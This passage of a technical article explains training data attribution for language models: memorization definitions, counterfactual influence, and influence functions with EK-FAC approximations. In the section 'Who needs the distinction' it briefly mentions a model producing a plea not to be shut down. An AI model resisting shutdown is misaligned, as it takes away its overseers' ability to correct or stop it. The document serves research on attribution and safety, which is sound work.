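# Separating general skill from stored content in training data attribution

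## How a model can depend on its training data

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. Much current work applies them to large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. Researchers hope the estimates can distinguish two ways a model depends on that text. A model may answer with a general skill, an ability that works on many inputs, including ones absent from training. Or it may reproduce stored content, which is information specific to particular training items, such as a passage or a rare fact. The two are hard to separate because the same training process produces both and stores both in the model's weights.

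### Weights, loss and gradients

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". Repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text, and running the model again produces longer outputs.

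The weights are the numbers that turn the input text into those probabilities. They start out random, so the early predictions are worthless. The larger version of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI with openly published training data, has 32 billion weights. The file of weights contains no readable documents or table of facts, so there is no entry for "Berlin" to look up. The model stores whatever it retains of a training text in the same numbers it uses to process every other text.

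Training uses a measure of error called the loss. The training program hides the next token of a real text, reads the probability the model gives it, and computes a penalty, which is small if the probability was high and large if it was low. The average penalty over the training text measures how badly the model predicts that text.

For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss on a given example would rise if that weight increased slightly from its current value. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) uses the common picture of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights, the height is the loss, and each step follows the steepest way down. The same rule applies when a model has billions of weights and the landscape has billions of dimensions.

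Each training example changes the model's weights slightly. If a web page states that a certain library opened in 1963, its gradient moves the weights towards settings that make "1963" a little more probable after the preceding words. Because the model uses the same weights for all other text, the update also slightly changes other predictions, perhaps for other years or other libraries. Similarly, a worked geometry exercise makes the next symbols of that exercise more probable, and part of the update may help with any exercise of the same form.

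In practice, the program averages the gradients of many examples before it takes a step. It takes a very large number of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones or partly undo them. The size of a change also depends on when an example appears in training, because a sentence that the model already predicts well produces almost no change. The final weights are the accumulated result of these changes, with no record of which text caused which change.

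### A speech, a library and a slope

Three outputs make the problem concrete, all from published attribution studies.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address as a prompt. The continuation they studied begins "We are met on a great battle-field of that war" and includes the next two sentences. The AI assistant in their study could complete the passage.

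The library example comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They asked a model with 35 billion weights, "In which year did the Beinecke Library open?" The Beinecke, Yale University's rare book library, opened in 1963, and the model answered correctly.

They also asked a model with 7 billion weights for the slope of the line through the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). From the first point to the second, y rises by 19 and x falls by 19, so the slope is −1, which is the answer the model gave. The numbers are arbitrary enough that this pair of points presumably does not appear in the model's training data, although nobody has searched all of it to make sure.

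The speech seems to be stored content, the slope seems to be skill, and the library seems to be stored content of a looser kind. A model cannot work out the year a building opened from general principles, so some training text must have supplied it, though the model can give the year without repeating any sentence from that text. The library question still mixes the two kinds of dependence, because the model must also be able to handle questions of the form "in which year did X open", an ability that applies to any number of buildings.

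### Why the output alone does not settle it

Grosse and colleagues point out that a model could arrive at any given output in many ways, from plain memorization to creative problem solving. For example, a model that correctly gives −1 as the slope of the line through two points may have computed it, recalled a page with the same two points, or chosen −1 because small whole numbers are common answers in school exercises about slopes.

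In this case, the model's written working makes the matter harder to decide. The model found the two differences correctly and wrote down their ratio, 19 over −19, which is already the slope. It then wrote that it would multiply the ratio by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line". That step is wrong, and done properly it would have given 1. The model still answered −1, so the calculation as written did not produce the final answer.

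Test scores are open to a similar doubt. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40 percent of the words of well-known riddles and measured how closely their completions matched the rest. The models that reproduced more riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them. On altered versions, where the familiar answer no longer applied, closer recall of the original was associated with lower accuracy. A correct answer to a famous riddle is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and the same should hold for any question that circulates widely with its answer.

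Altering a question can help show whether a model recalls the answer or reasons its way to it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how this works for mathematics problems. If a small edit changes the meaning, a model that relies on recall will tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should change it. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the model that reasons should still answer correctly, while the one that relies on recall may fail.

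Such tests are easy to run and often informative, but they can miss memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) compares models' accuracy on existing and new *xiehouyu*, Chinese sayings built like riddles, and treats a drop on the new ones as a sign of memorization. The drop gives only a lower bound, because a model that has memorized the old sayings and can also work out new ones shows no drop. Similarly, success on an altered slope question shows that the model can compute slopes, but not that it computed the answer to the original question. Behavioural tests of this kind also don't identify which training texts were responsible, which people need to know if they want to remove a text or claim credit for it.

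### What attribution asks, and the retraining ideal

In training data attribution, a researcher picks a model output, called the query, and asks how it would have differed if the training data had been different. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as the change in a model's output that would result from removing a training example or reweighting it, which means making it count for more or less in the loss.

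This question is about causes, so a text search cannot answer it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between causal influence and similar wording. A page that gives the Beinecke's opening year may have had almost no effect if the model had already learned the year from ten other pages. The model's answer about the slope may have depended a good deal on a geometry lesson that never mentions 93 or 74.

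If we could answer the causal question, the pattern of answers might reveal the kind of dependence. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary by the AI company Anthropic of work by Grosse and colleagues, explains that if a model splices together passages from its training data, the most influential passages for a response should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. If those passages are related to the response only by theme, the model has probably acquired something more abstract.

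The question must be made more specific before anyone can answer it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to change about the training example, and how to produce the altered model. The choice of behaviour is easy to overlook. For example, removing a page might cut the probability of "1963" from 90 to 60 percent, which is a large change in probability but leaves the model's most likely answer the same.

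Once those choices are made, a direct way to test whether the model depends on an example is to delete that example from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the two models on the query. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, needs no theory of how the model works inside, and it is the ideal that most attribution methods try to approximate.

Retraining a large model once for each document left out is too expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors and cost roughly $2.75 million. Its main training mix holds about 3.15 billion web documents. Retraining the model once without each document, one run after another on the same machines, would take some 480 million years. Olmo 3 is also cheap by the standards of the field. In *The price of the frontier*,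 Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive training runs, as of July 2026, at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

One run per document would not be enough, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and that variation can easily hide the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026) ran the leave-one-out experiment for just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, all with matched starting weights and data order, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Some schemes reduce the compute by retraining on subsets of the data, but these still take hundreds of runs, according to *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods.

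Even with enough compute, leave-one-out retraining often can't distinguish skill from stored content. The Gettysburg Address appears on a great many web pages, so a model retrained without one of them will almost certainly still recite the speech. Similarly, a model retrained without one lesson on slopes will very likely still compute slopes. The speech is stored content and computing slopes is presumably a skill, but in both cases removing a single document makes no clear difference. Only the library year, which may rest on a handful of pages, is likely to show a clear effect. When applied to one document at a time, the method therefore mostly detects how many other documents teach the same thing.

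Removing documents in groups separates skill from stored content better than removing them one at a time. A model retrained without any copy of the speech should lose the speech and little else, whereas a model retrained without any lesson on slopes should get worse at finding slopes in general, whatever numbers a problem uses. But somebody has to decide which documents belong in each group, and this is far from obvious for a skill, since arithmetic, algebra and computer code might all contribute to it.

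For large models, researchers estimate the effect of each training example from the trained model, without retraining, and give the example an influence score for each query. At small scale, they can check these scores by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining, and measuring whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The retraining test in the work on bidirectional gradient optimization, for example, removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked samples for each of four queries, at most 0.6 percent of a small training set, and trained the model again from scratch.

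### Who needs the distinction

When a model solves a mathematics problem or produces a plea not to be shut down, it may be combining passages from its training data, or it may be using a detailed model of the world. Grosse and colleagues note that knowing which would change both forecasts of AI progress and approaches to making AI systems safe.

Developers face this question when someone asks them to remove a work from a model. If the model can recite the work, they have something specific to remove. But if the model learned to write dialogue from thousands of works including this one, removing this work's contribution may have no noticeable effect, and trying to remove more could damage the model's ability to write dialogue.

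Rights holders and courts want to know where an output came from. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of nearly verbatim words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from every commercial model tested. Much of the models' other output copied no wording but reused plot elements, themes and character names. Comparing the output with the book reveals copied wording, but it is much less useful for determining how much of the looser resemblance comes from the book itself and how much comes from reviews, summaries and fan fiction about it.

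In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that attribution affects users as well as writers and publishers, because users may plagiarize a source without knowing it. They also observe that a commonplace such as "grass is green" needs no attribution, while a newsworthy claim does, and that many cases in between are unclear. They add that attribution requires knowing what the training data were, which commercial services do not disclose. An author who suspects that a model has drawn on her book can therefore compare texts but cannot run any of the experiments described above.

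## What counts as memorization and what counts as generalization

A model that continues a chapter word for word from its opening has memorized the passage under one widely used definition. Under other definitions, whether the model has memorized the passage depends on how well it would have done without training on the passage, or on how many bits of information about the passage it holds. The same text can count as memorized under one definition and not under another, and none of these definitions exactly matches the distinction between stored content and general skill.

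### Reciting a passage from its opening

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes the recitation test as (k, ℓ)-extractability. A string is extractable if the model, given a prefix of k tokens, correctly predicts the next ℓ tokens. Experiments often set both k and ℓ to 50. Some researchers also accept a near match, or allow any prompt that produces the text.

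The test is easy to run because it needs only the finished model and the text. But a model can also produce text that it hasn't stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Lesci and colleagues point out that the test shows memorization only if the model would have failed it without training on the string. That assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage, but much less so for a short or predictable one.

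Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, estimated how often the assumption fails. After "The murder was committed by", a model may give "John Doe" a high probability because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore divided the probability of each ending after its own opening by its average probability after 5,000 random openings from the training data. A low ratio means that the ending is likely almost anywhere. Between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that the largest models in the open OPT and Llama families could reproduce had a low ratio. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them politicians, celebrities or countries. Even in a set of 100-token sequences that each occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent had a low ratio.

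These shares depend on the cut-off, which Tiwari and colleagues set using endings they knew to be easy to predict. The ratio also identifies only endings that are common, not ones the model computes. If the model can add, the answer 125,259 is very likely after the question 48,213 + 77,046 and very unlikely after a random opening. The ratio is therefore large, and the calculated answer counts as memorized.

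### Comparing with models that never saw the passage

A different definition handles the sum correctly. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training document x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[performance on x when trained with x] − E[performance on x when trained without x]

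Here E is the average over random subsets of the training data and the randomness of training. A page that contains the sum gets a score near zero, because models trained without the page can add just as well.

To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three text collections. For each collection, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had trained on each document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. They measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was right. If models trained with a document got 80 percent right and the others got 45 percent, the score would be 0.35.

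In a collection of news articles, an announcement written in capital letters scored 0.65, while an automatically generated report on stock options scored 0.04. A low score can mean that a text was easy to predict, but the hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

The influence of a text x on a text x′, written infl(x ⇒ x′), is the average performance on x′ with x in the training data minus the average without it. When x′ is x itself, this is called self-influence, and it equals counterfactual memorization.

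Lesci and colleagues object that an average over many training runs describes a model architecture, not a particular deployed model. Nobody can observe how well a particular model would have predicted a text without training on it, because the model did train on it. Lesci and colleagues estimate this using difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. They measure how much the log-probability of a batch of training texts rises from just before the model trains on it to some later point, then subtract the rise for texts the model never trained on. If the batch rose by 10 and the unseen texts by 6, they attribute the remaining 4 to training on the batch. This assumes that the batch would otherwise have improved as much as the unseen texts did.

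The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and many saved checkpoints. Larger models memorized more strongly and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches had left no statistically significant trace, and the most recent batches had left the strongest, so memorization in this sense depends on when in training it is measured. The method avoids retraining, but it gives averages over groups of texts, so it can't show whether a model memorized a particular passage.

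### Counting bits

Morris and colleagues divide the information a model holds about its training texts into unintended memorization, which concerns the specific dataset, and generalization, which concerns the process that produces such data. Their example is a training text containing a question about the value of 2^100 and the 31-digit answer. People expect a language model to do simple arithmetic, so a measure of memorization should not count digits the model could produce by arithmetic alone.

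They measure information by compression. A text to which a model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a better prediction gives a shorter code. They then compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the data:

unintended memorization of x = log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x)

If the reference model gives a passage probability 2^−200 and the trained model gives it 2^−20, the trained model has 180 bits of unintended memorization about the passage. If the reference model predicts the passage at least as well as the trained model, unintended memorization is zero, and all the information the trained model has about the passage counts as generalization.

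Random strings have no pattern to learn, so anything a model stores about them is memorization. Using such strings, Morris and colleagues found that small GPT-style models store at most about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from similar experiments with random labels and its own models, so the figure depends heavily on the setup.

On real text, predictions for unseen passages began to improve only once the training set exceeded the model's capacity, possibly because a model without room to store every text separately has to share information between them. Morris and colleagues also prompted their models with the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. With a large enough training set free of duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the remaining correct completions were due to generalization.

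This method's result depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a model trained on a larger collection that included the training set. If such a collection held many copies of the Gettysburg Address, the reference model could recite the speech too, and the method would count another model's recitation as generalization. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, which largely avoids the problem in their experiments, but ordinary web text contains many repeated passages.

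### A passage with a hundred copies

Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of a passage, and the trained model recites it with probability 0.99. Retraining without one copy lowers the probability to 0.98, and retraining without any of them lowers it to 0.001. Each copy has an influence of only 0.01, even though the model has memorized the passage.

In this invented case, the 100 small effects add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole group, but effects don't always add up this way. If 20 copies are enough to teach the model the passage, removing any one of the 100 changes nothing. The individual influences then sum to zero, even though removing the whole group still stops the model from reciting the passage.

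Training on random subsets doesn't solve the problem of duplicated passages. If a passage appears in 100 documents and each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, a model that lacks one copy still has about 25 of the other 99. The chance that it has none of them is less than one in a trillion. Models trained without that copy can therefore recite the passage almost as well as models trained with it.

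Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in news articles. Among some 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, counterfactual memorization tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). They wanted a measure that behaves this way because they aimed to find rare information and set aside common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is a city in France. By contrast, models recite text more readily when it is repeated frequently.

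Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both on the same data. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on short question-and-answer records. A thousand records appeared once. Another hundred each appeared with four near-duplicates that had one token of the answer replaced. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and computed the influence of every record on every other.

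| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-influence (reduction in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the original (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, but the model's answers matched them about five times as closely. Most of these matches were still partial. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model reproduced most of the original wording but replaced the fish wholesaler Lee Lantz with "John L. L. Smith".

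Self-influence alone would suggest that the model memorized the repeated records less. Looking at all the influences on a record corrects this, because several records with similarly large influence suggest that the record has near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and it led them to pairs of nearly identical images.

Influence patterns become less useful for separating memorization from generalization as the number of copies of a text grows. With thousands of copies, no single copy's influence stands out from the noise, and the pattern looks the same as for a general skill learned from thousands of exercises. A researcher then has to read the influential documents to tell the two apart.

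Near-duplicates also make it harder to say what counts as generalization. In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained models on up to 180 garbled versions of a target sentence, each sharing only 20 percent of the target's tokens. As they replaced garbled versions with exact copies, counterfactual memorization rose. They treat predicting the sentence from the garbled versions as generalization. But a model that does this has pieced together one sentence, which helps it with little else. That is closer to stored content than to a general skill, even if no training document contains the whole sentence.

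### Number of sources and range of use

These disagreements arise partly because "memorized" can refer to two separate properties. One is how many sources the model learned something from, and the other is how many different outputs the model can use it for. In the grid below, answers that express the same content in different words count as one output.

| | Learned from few sources | Learned from many sources |
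|---|---|---|
| **Used for one output** | The year the Beinecke Library opened | The capital of France |
| **Used for many outputs** | A cipher that only one document explains | Finding the slope of a line |

Suppose one page in the training data explains a cipher that reverses each word and moves every letter three places along the alphabet, and the model learns to apply it to any message. Without that page, the model would lack the ability, so the page has a large influence. But the ability is a general skill, because it works on messages that never appeared in training. By contrast, the model has stored the capital of France as a specific fact, yet removing any one page that states it would make no difference.

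Counterfactual memorization, like leave-one-out retraining, mostly reflects the number of sources, while the distinction between skill and stored content is about the range of use. The two agree for the library year and the slope, which may be why people often treat them as the same, but they disagree for the cipher and the capital.

To measure a document's range of use, we need its influence on many other texts, infl(x ⇒ x′) for many x′. The cipher page taught a skill if it improves the encoding of new messages, and left stored content if it only improves the prediction of near-copies of itself. Among the news articles Zhang and colleagues studied, those with low memorization scores had little influence on any unseen article. Those with very high scores also tended to have less influence than those with middling scores, perhaps because many were low-quality text. The strongest influences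 were between nearly identical articles. Zhang and colleagues suspected that larger models might show strong influence between texts that share meaning but no wording, such as the cipher page and a new message.

How widely a model can use something it has learned is a matter of degree. A model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France to answer a question about embassies, and a method it has learned may work for only three kinds of problem. The grid separates clear cases but doesn't define a boundary between them.

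### Why accuracy may require memorizing rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that for some kinds of data, a model becomes less accurate if it keeps only general patterns and discards the details of individual examples. His argument is about classifiers, which assign labels such as "bird" to inputs such as photographs. A classifier memorizes an example's label if it is much more likely to give that label when the example is in the training data than when it is not. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this definition to language models.

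The argument has five premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and a great many are rare, so a training set of n examples includes many subpopulations that appear only once.
2. For a good share of these lone examples, the learning algorithm can't work out the label from the rest of the data. It can get them right only by memorizing them.
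3. Learning the label of one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
4. A single example doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is. Its frequency may be around 1/n, in which case similar examples will probably turn up again, or it may be so rare that learning it is almost useless.
5. Subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n together make up a substantial share of the data.

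An algorithm that skips the lone examples therefore loses accuracy on the useful ones. To avoid this loss, an algorithm has to memorize the useless ones too, because it can't tell which are useful. This can even apply to mislabelled examples, if the label in the data is more likely to be right than any other.

Feldman also calculates the cost. In the simplest version of his model, where the labels are correct and each subpopulation is a single point, the expected error satisfies

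error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples the classifier gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The term α(1−α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of seeing the subpopulation exactly once in n examples, so τ₁ is its expected frequency given that it appeared once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. There, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17 percent of the examples appear once. With ten classes, an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is itself about 15 percent.

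The fifth premise matters a great deal. Feldman proves that if every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than 1/n, ignoring the lone examples barely increases error, however many there are. Whether the third premise holds depends on the learning algorithm. Feldman shows that it holds for some simple algorithms under certain conditions and argues that it is likely to hold for neural networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

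Experiments in image classification support Feldman's theory. Feldman describes later work with Chiyuan Zhang in which removing memorized examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. They also found pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image sharply lowered accuracy on the paired test image and had no significant effect on other test images. This directly supports the third premise. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) also tested the theory on language tasks.

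If Feldman is right, memorization and generalization overlap. A model that memorizes the label of a single photograph of a rare bird may then recognize other photographs of that species. Removing everything it memorized would remove that ability too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also be able to combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases.

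It may still be possible to separate useful from useless memorization after training. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, notes that rare examples generally have high self-influence, but only some strongly influence the prediction of any test example. However, the test set has to contain suitable cases, because a photograph of a rare bird will look useless if the set has no other photograph of that species.

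Feldman's argument also leaves open how much of each example a model needs to store. A model may need to memorize a photograph's label, which takes only a few bits, without needing to memorize the whole photograph. Feldman mentions later work showing that, for some kinds of data, good accuracy can require information about entire examples. But *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) points out that results such as Feldman's show that a model retains some information about its data without showing which information. In the Beinecke Library example, Feldman's reasoning would explain why a model stores "1963", but not why it would store the wording of the pages that supplied the date.

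## How an influence score is computed and what it measures

A common way to compute an influence score is to use a formula called an influence function. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974 to measure how far a single observation can shift an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates how quickly the model's output would change if one example counted slightly more in the loss. It then extrapolates from that rate to estimate the effect of adding or removing a whole copy of the example, without actually doing so.

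### From one example to one number

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on example z. If one example, z_m, gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ) instead of J(θ). Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N removes it.

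The best weights now depend on ε, and the next step is to find how fast they move as ε grows from zero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new best weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It records the curvature, which is how fast the training loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Multiplying the new example's gradient by the inverse of H divides it by the curvature. The example therefore moves the weights very little in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply, and much further in directions where that loss is almost flat.

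The last step uses the chain rule to convert the movement of the weights into a change in the query. If f(θ) is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "1963" after the question about the Beinecke Library, then

influence of z_m on f = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*)

Multiplying this by 1/N predicts the effect of one added copy. Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores on that scale, so a score of 0.1 means another copy would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 0.1, making it about 10 percent more likely. Since f is a log-probability, its gradient is the negative of the gradient of the query's loss, and the two minus signs cancel. The score is therefore positive when the training example and the query push the weights in broadly the same direction, after the correction for curvature.

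An ordinary average shows what "first-order" means here. The average of ten measurements is the value that minimizes the mean squared distance from them. If the average is 5 and someone adds a measurement of 16, the formula predicts a new average of 6.1, and the true one is 6. The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line, and for an average the error shrinks as the data set grows.

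The straight line also means that the predicted effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one. The scores can therefore miss the combined effect of many duplicates, as in the earlier case of a passage with a hundred copies.

### What changes for a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of a language model. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, the curvature there is zero, and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum. Away from a minimum, the curvature can be negative, as on top of a ridge, and dividing by a negative number reverses the predicted change in the weights.

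Grosse and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = average over the training data of Jᵀ H_out J

In this formula, J is a matrix of the rates at which the network's outputs change with its weights, and H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is calculated as if the outputs changed linearly with the weights, so its only curvature comes from the loss function. For the loss that language models use, that curvature is never negative. The term λI, called damping, adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction has zero curvature.

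After these changes the score no longer approximates retraining from scratch. Juhan Bae and co-workers showed in 2022 that it approximates something they called the proximal Bregman response function. To compute that function, one starts from the finished model, whether or not its training converged, and adjusts the weights to make the sum of three terms as small as possible:

- the loss on the chosen example, multiplied by ε
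- the change in the model's predictions on its training data, measured by a quantity called the Bregman divergence
- the squared distance the weights have moved, multiplied by λ/2

The response function gives the adjusted weights for each ε, and the damped influence formula gives that function's slope at ε = 0. The score therefore estimates how a finished model would change if one example were given slightly more weight while the model's weights and other predictions had to stay close to their current values.

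Grosse and colleagues expect a local measure like this to miss large nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization of the model's internal representations. If a model learned the skill of computing slopes through that kind of reorganization, the lessons that triggered it could have low scores in the finished model.

### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

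G has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 10²¹ entries, so G is far too large to store or invert. An older method called LiSSA approximates the answer iteratively without building G, but it often needs thousands of steps per query, and each step takes at least as much compute as computing a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature matrix. The gradient of a layer's weights for one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two vary independently, the layer's curvature matrix splits into two smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million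 weights. Its full curvature matrix would have 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 285 million in total.

The eigenvectors of the two small matrices combine to give a set of directions in the layer's weights. The independence assumption holds only roughly, so EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction instead of deriving it from the two matrices. To apply the inverse, the program rewrites the query's gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus the damping, and converts the result back.

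The curvature needs fitting only once per model, and the division happens once per query. Each training example then costs one gradient and one dot product. Even so, computing a gradient for every text in the training data would cost about as much as the original training. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- They kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This is cheap, but it can discard abstractly related texts with different wording, and those are the best evidence of general skill.
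- They compressed the gradients of many queries so that all of them fitted in memory, then scored them together in one pass over unfiltered data. For most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences, which is still only a fraction of the training data.

They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Their scores therefore omit any influence that passes through attention.

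To check the EK-FAC approximation, Grosse and colleagues compared scores for 500 training examples with the proximal Bregman response function, on small standard data sets and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC matched the response function about as well as LiSSA did and was much faster, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. This shows that EK-FAC roughly computes the response function, but they left open how well that function captures what happens in training.

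### TracIn, TRAK and unrolling

The simplest alternative replaces the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the training and query gradients. TracIn sums these dot products over several training checkpoints, so it partly accounts for the model's history but not for curvature. TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection and corrects for curvature in the compressed space.

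Unrolling methods follow the training run itself. If the model saw an example at step t, leaving it out of that step would have changed the weights by the learning rate η times the example's gradient, and every later step would have altered that change. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard formula for plain gradient descent:

change in query loss ≈ η ∇L(query)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηH_s) over all later steps s] × ∇L(example)

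H_s is the curvature at step s. In a direction with curvature h, each later step multiplies the example's remaining effect by 1 − ηh, so the effect fades faster where curvature is higher. SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and approximating each one.

### An illustration with two directions

As an example, an invented model has only two directions in its weights, one shared and one rare. Many training examples depend on the shared direction, so its curvature is 10, while few depend on the rare direction, so its curvature is 0.1. A training example and a query both have the loss gradient (1, 0.2), with the shared direction first.

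The plain dot product is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04, and about 96 percent of it comes from the shared direction. With inverse-curvature weighting and damping of 0.1, the shared part becomes 1/10.1 ≈ 0.099 and the rare part becomes 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. About 67 percent of the score now comes from the rare direction, although neither gradient has changed.

The amount of damping matters too:

| Calculation | Shared part | Rare part | Share from the rare direction |
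|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 1.000 | 0.040 | 4% |
| Inverse curvature, damping 1 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 29% |
| Inverse curvature, damping 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.200 | 67% |
| Inverse curvature, damping 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.364 | 78% |

Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. Here the damping would be about 0.5, and 41 percent of the score would come from the rare direction.

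With unrolling, how much each part contributes to the score depends on when the example appeared in training. At a learning rate of 0.05, each later step halves the shared part and shrinks the rare part by only half a percent. If the example appeared in the last step, the rare part supplies 4 percent of the score, as in the dot product. If it appeared five steps earlier, the rare part supplies 56 percent, and at ten steps earlier, about 97 percent.

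The choice of method therefore changes which kind of dependence a score emphasizes. A dot product gives more weight to what an example has in common with much of the training data, while inverse-curvature weighting gives more to what is unusual about it. Under either method, different combinations of the two can produce the same total. With inverse-curvature weighting and damping of 0.1, for instance, the example above scores 0.299. A training example with gradient (3.02, 0), which acts only through the shared direction, gets the same score, as does one with gradient (0, 0.299), which acts only through the rare direction.

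Curvature reflects how much of the training data depends on a direction, not how many tasks the direction serves. A model might rely mostly on low-curvature directions to use a cipher explained on a single page, even though the cipher works on any message. It might use high-curvature directions to recall the capital of France, because many pages mention it. Experiments on removing memorized text, described later, test how far shared directions can be read as skill and rare ones as stored content.

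### Early evidence against the scores

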